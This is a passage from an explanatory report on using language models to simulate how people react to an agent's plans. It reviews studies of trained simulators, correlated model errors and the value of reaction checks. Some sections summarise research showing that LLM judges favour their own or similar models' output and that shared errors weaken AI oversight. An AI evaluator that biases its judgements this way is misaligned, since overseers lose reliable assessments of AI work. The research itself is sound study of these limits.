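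The models also learned to use the description of the group. Suh and colleagues trained them on only two levels of education, but naming a level the models hadn't seen still moved their predictions in roughly the right direction. Predictions improved about as much for age groups missing from the training data as for those included in it.

Training on only the most common answer worked worst of the methods compared. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained gave better results than starting from a chat model, whose probabilities were heavily concentrated on one answer.

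More training data helps, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions gave at least 72% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing one model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a dataset 25 times as large, or about 80,000 questions.

The test topics were partly new, but 12 of the 14 Pew surveys used for testing took place before any of the training surveys. A model trained on opinions from 2022 may be good at reconstructing those from 2018, but an agent needs to predict what people will think next month.

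### Training on choices in psychology experiments

Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on what people did in experiments, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The dataset contains over 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, each written out as text. During training, the model was scored only on how well it predicted people's choices, not the instructions.

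They first tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out, then on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. The table converts the penalties they report into the typical probability (geometric mean) each model gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
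| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

These tests differ in how demanding they are. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the underlying task. The third option was new to one kind of task, but the training data included other games with more than three options. Only logical reasoning was a new domain, and that result is hard to interpret. The questions were based on a law school admission test that gives five options per question. If every response was a choice among five, giving each option an equal chance would produce 20%, slightly better than Centaur.

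Centaur is also usually given a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. That helps with the fortieth round of a slot-machine game, but the association has not sent these tenants similar notices before. Binz and colleagues ran a harder test, on only three tasks, in which they gave Centaur its own earlier choices instead. In one of these, a two-step decision task, it reproduced the mix of strategies found among people, some of whom plan ahead while others just repeat what worked.

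Much of the criticism concerns what we can infer about the mind from Centaur's accuracy. Binz and colleagues consider the model a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges its strong performance but raises theoretical concerns about treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also disputes how far prediction can count as explanation.

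Evidence from the original study partly answers this objection. After training, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, though the researchers had never trained it on brain data. This suggests some similarity to people in internal processing as well as behavior, but a statistical match with brain activity doesn't show that Centaur works the same way as the brain.

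To choose a notice, an agent needs some reason to expect good predictions on unfamiliar tasks, though it doesn't need a theory of the mind. A mechanism shared by the model and people would have been one such reason. Without it, the agent has only the test results, which are weaker on less familiar tasks.

### Training on the human side of conversations

Microsoft trained UserLM-8b, released in 2025, to write users' messages from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model receives a short description of what the user wants and the conversation so far, then writes the next message or ends the conversation. Being able to leave early makes it more like a real customer than a model that politely continues until the agent succeeds.

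In simulated conversations about maths and coding, GPT-4o completed 74.6% of tasks when a prompted model played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. This fits the finding that prompted models simulate customers who are too easy to serve. But a simulated user who is harder to serve isn't necessarily more realistic. For example, a simulated tenant who answered every question with "dunno" would also lower the repairs chatbot's success rate. Researchers would need to have people do the same tasks with GPT-4o to find out whether 57.4% is the better estimate.

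People asking ChatGPT for help also differ from tenants with a leaking ceiling. ChatGPT users can close the chat and try again later, and few of them blame ChatGPT for the problem they want help with.

### When training removes the variety

Ziaei used the World Values Survey to measure how the spread of answers changes over successive stages of training. The models received a persona of about 60 words for each respondent, including details such as age, religion and trust in others, and answered six questions left out of the survey training. The last two columns show the spread of simulated answers within each country, where 1 means the same standard deviation as among real people.

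| Llama 3.1 70B | Exact matches | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training to follow instructions | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The pretrained model's answers varied too much, and to the same degree for Western and non-Western countries. Training it to follow instructions roughly halved the overall spread of answers while barely improving accuracy, and the spread shrank much more for non-Western countries. Training on survey answers then improved accuracy but reduced the spread further. For Nigeria, the final model's answers had only 11% of the spread of human answers.

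This is better evidence that post-training causes underdispersion than most earlier comparisons, because it compares the same model at different stages of training. But it covers only six questions, and the pretrained model needed a differently formatted prompt.

The study is mostly about variety within countries, but on one question the final model also failed to reproduce the differences between countries. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 people in 11 countries. Real Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

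Overall, the final model kept half of the spread in human responses. Losing that much spread was enough to remove all 46 expected complaints from the tenant forecast.

Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the final model's answers and increased the spread only from 0.50 to 0.51, probably because the model had become almost certain of each answer. Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1.

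Ziaei tried to make a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, match the human distribution by rewarding each answer according to how common it was in the country, but the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Under this reward, the model scores highest by always giving the most common answer. In the tenant example, if "registers" scores 0.6 points and "doesn't register" scores 0.4, always choosing "registers" averages 0.6, while the correct 60/40 mix averages 0.52.

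Taking 5% of the answers from a model without survey training helped somewhat. On a separate set of test answers, it raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36.

These results are compatible with the gains from SubPOP and SocSci210. Survey training brought the largest model closer to the human distribution, reducing the distance from 0.69 to 0.55, because its averages improved even as the spread shrank. But the distance had been 0.52 after pretraining, so by this measure survey training only reversed most of the increase from post-training.

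The training methods also differed. Suh and colleagues trained on whole distributions and read off the probability of every answer, whereas Ziaei's large model learned from contrasting pairs and gave one answer per persona. When Ziaei trained the smaller Qwen model on individual answers instead, its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. A model that gives a single best guess also inevitably loses some spread. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these personas would keep about 31% of the human spread, nearly three times what the final model kept for Nigeria.

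### Building the persona into the model

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, tried to preserve differences between people by taking the persona out of the prompt. Their method, PARADE, stores the effect of each characteristic as a small set of adjustments to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. To simulate an older widow in rural Brazil, the program adds up the relevant sets:

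new weights = original weights + adjustment for answering surveys + sum of (importance × adjustment for each characteristic)

PARADE trains the adjustment for answering surveys on questions with random answers, so the model learns the format without learning anyone's opinions. It trains the other adjustments on data from real respondents. For the World Values Survey, PARADE needs 107 sets in total, compared with more than 3.4 million if every possible combination of the eight characteristics had its own set.

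Cao and colleagues tested it on new people and new questions from the same survey. The figures show the distance from the human distribution.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt | 0.266 | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| Fine-tuning without personas | 0.288 | 0.318 | 0.306 |
| CuMA, another method that trains with demographics | 0.248 | 0.234 | 0.208 |
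| PARADE | 0.172 | 0.176 | 0.131 |

Fine-tuning without personas did worse than prompting. This was inevitable on this measure, because the model was given only the question and couldn't tell one person from another. A model fine-tuned with the persona in the prompt, like those trained on SubPOP, would be a more useful baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

PARADE did about as well on combinations of characteristics that were missing from the training data, as long as each characteristic appeared there separately. Its lead was less consistent on a second collection of surveys. With Ministral, a prompt that first turned the demographics into a life story came slightly closer to the human answers than PARADE (0.163 compared with 0.172, where lower is closer).

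PARADE may not solve the problem Ziaei found, because Cao and colleagues combined the answers from all countries before measuring the distance. The combined answers could look realistically varied even if every simulated Nigerian gave one answer and every simulated German another. PARADE also adds up characteristics, which leaves out some of the ways they interact. For example, living in the countryside may matter far more to a widow of 80 than to a student, and PARADE has no separate adjustment for that combination.

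### What was new in the tests

An agent's action is usually new, and people will respond to it after the model's training has ended. The most relevant tests would therefore use entire studies that were not in the training data and events that happened after training.

| Training | New in the test |
|---|---|
| SocSci210 | 40 whole experiments |
| Suh and colleagues | Questions, some groups, another organisation's survey |
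| Binz and colleagues | People, then a new story, task and domain |
| Ziaei | Six questions from the same survey |
| Cao and colleagues | People, questions and combinations of characteristics from the same surveys |

SocSci210 comes closest to testing what an agent does when it chooses between messages, because the models had to predict experiments they hadn't trained on. None of the five papers trained a model on data up to a certain date and then tested it on what people said or did later. A housing association could therefore train a simulator on five years of tenants' letters and still not know how well it would predict their reactions in the first winter after a large rent rise.

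### From better answers to better decisions

None of these studies gave an agent a trained simulator and measured whether people responded better to what the agent then did. A more faithful simulation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. If a simulation overestimates registrations by 15 points for both Notice A and Notice C, training that corrects both figures won't change which notice the agent sends.

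The company that sends 5,000 payment reminders a day could test this directly. It could train a simulator on customers' responses to reminders sent up to June, then divide July's customers at random into three groups. The same agent would choose reminders using the trained simulator for the first group, using the original model for the second, and at random for the third. If the first group didn't pay more often than the second, the training would have made no useful difference to the agent, even if the simulated customers now resembled real ones more closely.

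## What happens when an agent's own model plays the people it will affect?

The housing association's agent may use one language model to draft the notice, play the 200 tenants who read it, and sum up their replies. Suppose the model assumes that anyone without internet access has a relative who will book repairs for them, so its notice mentions the phone line only in passing. When the same model plays a 71-year-old who has never been online, she reads the notice and calls her daughter. The other simulated tenants without internet access do much the same. The agent counts their replies as approval, but those replies only repeat the assumption behind the notice.

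### Why 200 simulated tenants may count as three

An average over many people is accurate only if their errors differ. Let σ be the typical error of one simulated person and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of n simulated people then has an error with this variance:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Simulating more people (a larger n) shrinks only part of the error. The part that all the simulated people share, ρσ², stays the same size. The table assumes that each simulated tenant's approval score, out of 100, is typically off by 20 points.

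| Simulated tenants | Error if independent (ρ = 0) | Error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 11.0 |

With ρ = 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.3035 for 200 tenants, and 1/0.3035 is about 3.3, so the 200 tenants provide about as much information as three independent ones. The agent could easily conclude that its average is accurate to a point or two when it is off by 11 points.

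In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), two agents compete for the approval of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini. The researchers repeated the experiments with demographic profiles in place of biographies. This tests whether the results depend on the style of persona, but GPT-4o mini still plays every persona, so any errors it makes in simulating people remain.

Extra personas can even make a forecast worse. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a test in which a panel of ten personas ranked headlines from the website Upworthy less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. If the personas had only shared the single prompt's errors, the panel would have done about as well, so they probably added errors of their own.

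### Why the winning draft looks better than it is

Choosing the draft with the highest score creates a different error. If the agent scores several equally good drafts and each score contains some random noise, the winner is usually a draft whose score was raised by the noise. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if no single estimate is biased.

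The size of the disappointment depends on the number of drafts and on s, the standard deviation of the noise. The last column uses an assumed s of 4 percentage points of registrations.

| Equally good drafts | Winner looks too good by | With s = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51s | 10.0 points |

The association was willing to hire a temporary worker for a gain of 5 points. An agent that writes ten equally good versions of a notice will, on average, report a gain of more than 5 points from noise alone.

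This problem is less serious when the drafts really differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the winner looks 0.54 standard deviations better than it is, and it is the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by two, the winner looks 0.21 standard deviations better than it is, and it is the best option 92% of the time.

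Agents that keep revising their own work run into the same problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. The program kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of test items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. When the program reused the same 16 items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on items it had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

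Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh items removed the average exaggeration, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The housing agent can similarly score its chosen notice on new personas. But Hu and Tang's items had known correct answers, whereas the same model plays the new personas. Using new personas therefore corrects for chance in which personas were drawn, but not for the model's own preferences.

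### When the writer and the readers share a taste

Suppose a housing officer's plain notice would get 62% of tenants to register and the agent's notice would get 60%. If the simulation is off by the same amount for both notices, the officer's still comes out ahead. But suppose the model playing the tenants responds to the agent's reassuring opening paragraph, which adds 6 points in the simulation but has no effect on real tenants. The simulation then puts the agent's notice ahead, 66% to 62%.

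A preference like this is harder to deal with than random noise because the agent keeps writing what the simulated readers like. Each extra draft gives it another chance to find a notice they will favor, even if real readers won't. The Diplomacy plans showed the same pattern, as their predicted gains kept rising while their real gains didn't.

The best evidence for a shared taste comes from *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same thing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published version of that experiment, in which five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. Averaged over all writers and choosers, models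 chose the model-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for paper abstracts and 63% for film summaries.

If the association compares the agent's draft with one written by an officer, the simulated tenants may therefore favour the agent's draft even if real tenants would prefer the officer's. But the models in the experiment were choosing as assistants, and might choose differently when playing a tenant.

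Żatuchin also checked whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. For products, they chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5%. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. So language models in general seem to share this taste, and another company's model may well have it too. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

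Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models rated their own output above other text that human annotators considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own output.

Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A judge model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will then often choose its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. Only 51% of the earlier examples the paper re-examined remained statistically significant after this comparison.

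The distinction matters less to the tenants than to the researchers. If the model fails to predict that a sentence about "legacy booking channels" will confuse people, it will approve the sentence no matter who wrote it.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Using another developer's model to play the tenants helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the agent's own model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

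More accurate models shared more errors. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies, so using a model from a different company removes little of this overlap.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to predicting a human reaction, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula above, any number of such models would be worth at most about one and a half independent ones. However, people can reasonably disagree about a CV, so some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion between the models and the researchers.

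Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how similar mistakes affect judging. Their measure of similarity removes the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nine models judged whether the answers of 39 others were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

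Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A panel of today's best models may therefore make less varied mistakes than a panel of mediocre ones, though it should still be more accurate.

Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

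Multiple-choice tests don't show whether models also generate the same complaints. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The answers were scored for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

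*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In new data from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Nobody gave the requests to people, who might also compare time to a river often.

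### The nearest tests on people's reactions

No published study from 2026 or earlier seems to have tested whether an agent forecasts reactions to its own plans less accurately when its own model plays the people affected. The closest work compares simulated survey answers or simulated customers.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared their answers with real surveys. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. If the errors had been independent, averaging the six models would have left only 17% of the variance. Because so much of the error was shared, averaging all six would reduce the variance less than averaging two independent models.

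Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. The average error fell from 19.9 percentage points for single countries to 16.6 for differences between them. Comparing two notices should also cancel any error that affects both equally, but not a preference for one notice's wording. Zerhoudi didn't test using the simulation to search for a better plan.

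In the customer-service tests by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o always played the agent, and different models played the customer. The agent succeeded 67% to 71% of the time whether the customer was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Kimi K2 Thinking, so having the same model on both sides made no clear difference. But replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate by nearly 9 percentage points, although both come from the same developer.

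To test this directly, several models could each write notices and predict how tenants would react to all of them, as well as to some written by staff. The organisation would then send each notice to a random group of tenants and compare their reactions with the predictions. If models overrated their own notices more than other models' notices, the agent should use a different model to play the tenants. If they overrated all model-written notices equally, switching models would help little.

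Żatuchin's calculations suggest that such a test should use many models. With 200 choices for each combination of writer and judge, a study of five models would have a 66% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text, and a study of ten would have a 92% chance.

### Separating the planner from the simulator

A model from another developer can help the agent notice some of the planner's mistakes, even if it shares many others. Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among six models reveals which estimates are wrong, counting an estimate as wrong if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off. When one comparison between countries was wrong and another was acceptable, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time. For estimates about a single country, they did so 71% of the time.

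Rerunning one model was much less informative than running different models. For five of the six models, variation between repeated answers picked out that model's wrong comparison only 51% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Disagreement between models did so 75% to 80% of the time on the same estimates. An agent with money for 400 simulated tenants should therefore probably run 200 on each of two models instead of 400 on one.

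Agreement between the models is only weak evidence that a forecast is right. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share that were wrong fell only from 64% to 55%, excluding comparisons too uncertain to classify. The agent should treat disagreement as a reason to ask a person, but it should not send the notice just because the models agree.

The agent can also leave the goal, the earlier drafts and the planner's reasoning out of the simulated tenant's prompt, to hide who wrote the notice and why. If the prompt mentions the aim of getting most tenants registered, the model may respond in ways that help achieve it. Labels can matter too. Żatuchin cites a study in which merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed the score the judge gave it.

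Removing the label still leaves the style, however. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models were more certain about what comes next when reading their own text than other models' text, even when both writer and reader were playing a pirate or a scientist. The experiment measured certainty, not approval, but it suggests that a model's own writing remains familiar to it when it adopts a persona. Żatuchin also cites work in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The housing agent can't do this when comparing notices, because it is testing their wording.

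It is more promising to ask the model to look for the person who will object. The agent can ask which tenant a notice would harm, what the notice wrongly assumes about her, and what she would do next, instead of asking 200 simulated tenants whether they approve. The agent can use a good objection to improve the notice, but it shouldn't use the number of objections to measure opposition, because a model asked to find objections will nearly always find some.

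Without such a prompt, simulated people may object too little. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a finding that simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied, but they measured variety in metaphors. More varied objections also aren't necessarily more accurate.

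Collecting objections from several models is useful even though taking a majority vote among them often isn't. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of those right answers may have been lucky, and a majority vote discarded many of the others. A list keeps an objection that only one model produces, so a housing officer can check it. But if every model's output assumes that elderly tenants have daughters who help them, no list will include the objection that some tenants don't.

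### What a few real tenants can add

Real tenants can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose 20% of tenants would misread the notice as saying that the phone line is closing. If the association shows it to ten randomly chosen tenants and asks each to explain it, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will misread it this way. If the model never produces this misreading, simulating 2,000 tenants won't reveal it.

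Human answers from elsewhere can also correct part of a shared error, provided they concern the same question. Zerhoudi measured the models' error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions increased it to 24.6 points. A neighbouring association's experience with nearly the same notice is therefore likely to help more than last year's figures on rubbish collection.

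Even after such a correction, the association should have ten tenants read the final notice, including a few who aren't online. Ten readers are too few to show which of two decent notices is slightly better, but if two of them think they can no longer phone about a leak, the association has good reason to rewrite the notice, even if every simulated tenant understood it.

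## When is a reaction check worth running?

A reaction check is worth running only if the result could change what the agent does. Simulating 200 tenants takes minutes and costs little, but if the association will send Notice B whatever the simulated tenants reply, even a perfectly accurate check won't help it decide.

In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it chooses than by choosing now. The net value of a reaction check is that expected improvement minus the resources the check uses and any harm it does by making people feel safer than they are.

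### What a warning is worth

Suppose a message is worth 5 units to the agent if all goes well, but has a 4% chance of causing a backlash worth -100 units. Sending nothing is worth 0. The agent runs a check and sends the message only if the check raises no alarm. The check raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless messages.

- No check: 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8
- Check that catches 60% of backlashes: 0.96 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.4 × 100 = 2.72
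- Check that catches 20%: 0.96 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.12
- Check that catches 10%: 0.96 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.72

The first check adds 1.92 and the second adds 0.32. The third adds nothing, because acting on its alarms would lose 0.08, so the agent should ignore them. It is as likely to flag a harmless message as a harmful one. At this rate of false alarms, a check has to catch more than 12% of backlashes to be worth acting on.

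Even the best of these checks raises mostly false alarms. In 1,000 messages, it flags 24 of the 40 that would cause a backlash, along with 96 harmless ones. Withholding the flagged messages is still worthwhile because a backlash does so much more harm than a lost message. If the harm from a backlash were 20 instead of 100, the same check would add nothing.

A check also adds little when the decision is already clear. If the risk of a backlash were 10%, sending would be worth −5.5, so the agent should hold back. No result from the 20% check would justify changing that decision, and the 60% check would add only 0.05.

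An agent can do this kind of calculation itself, but it has to estimate the probabilities. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with language models deciding whether to ask a user another question. In one test, the models had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a medical condition, worth 10. With 0.05 points deducted per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using this method, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With 0.20 deducted, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. This may be partly because the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical conditions than for animals. An agent could likewise overestimate what it will learn from its own reaction check.

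### When silence does harm

When a check finds no problem, people may take that as approval. In the example, that result lowers the estimated risk of a backlash from 4% to 1.8% if it comes from the 60% check, but only to 3.6% if it comes from the 20% check.

Suppose a housing officer normally reviews every message. She catches 80% of backlashes, wrongly stops 5% of harmless messages, and uses 0.5 units of time on each review:

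0.96 × 0.95 × 5 − 0.04 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.5 = 3.26

If the agent skips the officer's review whenever the check raises no alarm, and still holds back whenever it does, the result falls to 2.72 with the 60% check and 1.12 with the 20% check. The better check, which added 1.92 without a reviewer, now subtracts 0.54, and the weaker one subtracts 2.14. Skipping the review would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 1.04 units with the better check, or 2.64 with the weaker one.

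Sending the alarms to the officer doesn't solve the problem, because the damage comes from the messages she never sees. If her mistakes and the check's are independent, the results are 2.64 and 1.36. This can happen even if the review stays in place, because an officer who has just seen 200 approving replies may read the notice less carefully.

The agent also rarely knows how good its check is. Suppose it tests the check on 100 old messages, four of which caused a backlash, and the check catches two. The true catch rate could be from about 7% to 93%. If the check caught 30 of 50 backlashes, the range would narrow to about 45% to 74%, but at a 4% backlash rate the agent would need around 1,250 old messages to find 50. Studies of simulated people mostly report average errors and correlations, which don't measure how many rare backlashes a simulation would catch. Until someone has measured that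 for similar messages, the agent shouldn't skip a review because the check predicted no backlash.

### Simulated people against simple records

A simulation should also predict reactions better than the agent could from the information it already has. In two 2026 studies that tested this on surveys, simple statistics predicted individual answers at least as well as the language models did.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude models and two Llama models predict people's answers from their demographics. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among similar people. On questions about American social attitudes, the best language model matched 58.9% of answers, the same as the lookup table, while a regression matched 62.2%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the best language model matched 27.7% and the lookup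 table 38.8%.

The models did much better at predicting the overall distribution of answers. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, most models came close to the American distribution. But a model can match the overall distribution and still make mistakes about groups that lead to bad decisions. In one test of which group, such as the oldest or the least educated, held a view most strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of those mistakes would matter little because the real groups barely differed.

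Sonnet also produced divisions that didn't exist. In 28% of the international comparisons, the real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points and the simulated ones by at least 25. On one question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, the gap between education levels was under 5 points in reality and 74 in the simulation. An association that relied on such a result might write a special notice for a group that doesn't need one.

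*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 *decision models* on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. Decision models are a new type of language model that gives a probability for every point on a scale instead of writing text. Each model received the profiles of 100 of the employees and predicted their answers to 68 questions. The comparison forecast ignored the profiles and used the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees as its prediction for everyone.

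All 14 decision models did worse than those frequencies, by 6% to 55%. The researchers also asked 31 ordinary language models the same questions 20 times for each of about 30 people and treated the repeated answers as a forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse, mainly because the answers varied too little, and a forecast that puts too much probability on one answer scores badly.

A regression on the profiles beat the plain frequencies by only 1.0%, so age, job, education and the other profile facts barely helped predict how a person would answer. A better model may not help much when the persona contains little useful information. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared successive releases in ten families of ordinary models, this time by how closely the whole simulated sample resembled the human one. The newest release was clearly worse than an earlier one in five families and clearly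 better in none.

Both studies gave the simple methods real answers to the same questions, which an agent planning something new won't have. They also measured what people said rather than what they did. Still, an agent that has records of similar actions should first test its simulation against those records. Cost won't be much of an obstacle, since all 14 decision models ran on 100 profiles for $1.27.

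### Other ways to find out

The next table adds other options to the earlier example. All the figures are invented and leave out the cost of using each option.

| What the agent does first | What it achieves | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the better simulated check | Catches 60% of backlashes, with 10% false alarms | 1.92 |
| Looks up past backlash rates | Finds 1% for routine messages and 16% for messages about charges | 2.36 |
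| Asks one random recipient | Has a 20% chance of hearing about the problem | 0.80 |
| Asks ten random recipients | Has an 89% chance of hearing about it | 3.57 |
| Sends to a tenth of recipients first | Notices half of the backlashes in time to stop | 1.80 |
| Asks a housing officer | Catches 80% of backlashes, with 5% false alarms | 2.96 |

The lookup assumes that a fifth of messages are about charges. The agent holds those back and sends the routine ones, which prevents 80% of backlashes. The lookup holds back more harmless messages than the simulated check does, but it still does better overall and needs only two numbers from the agent's records. With more data, a regression could combine several facts, such as the topic, the season and the size of the charge. Neither the lookup nor a regression can detect an unusually offensive sentence in an otherwise routine message, but a simulation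 might.

The figures for one and ten recipients assume that a fifth of recipients would notice the problem and that none would object to a harmless message. If each had a 3% chance of objecting to a harmless message, asking ten and withholding the message after any objection would add 2.31 instead of 3.57. The agent would do better to ask why a recipient objects before dropping the message. It can also choose whom to ask. If the problem is that people without internet access will think the phone line has closed, asking one tenant who has never been online may be more useful than asking ten chosen at random.

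Sending to a tenth of recipients first assumes that a backlash in that group does a tenth of the harm of a backlash among all recipients, and that the agent never stops by mistake. This approach often works for payment reminders, but not for public announcements. The agent also has to wait long enough to see the reaction, and an apology won't always undo the harm to the first group.

Unlike a simulation, a small survey also keeps getting more accurate as you ask more people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates how many real people a model's answers are equivalent to. It takes survey questions with known human answers and calculates a margin of error from a growing number of simulated answers. The margin shrinks as answers are added, until it misses the real average too often. In the paper's illustration, 40% of people give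 a certain answer, but the simulated answers converge on 60%. After about 18 simulated answers, the margin no longer includes 40%.

Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's simulated answers to American opinion questions were about as informative as answers from 58 people. For predicting whether pupils would answer maths questions correctly, the eight models tested were each equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. Most of these models are now old, and the figures apply only to questions similar to those used to calculate them. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a new action. If it is anywhere near 58, an organisation that can ask 60 suitable people in a day has little reason to rely on a simulation to estimate the average reaction.

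### An objection without a probability

Even a check with the wrong percentages can produce an objection worth acting on, and wrong objections take fairly little time to review. An officer who spends two minutes on each of ten objections finishes in 20 minutes. If only one is right, and she deals with it by moving the phone number to the top, she may prevent damage to a tenant's ceiling. She can check an objection against what she knows about the tenants, which is much harder to do with a forecast that 6% of them will complain.

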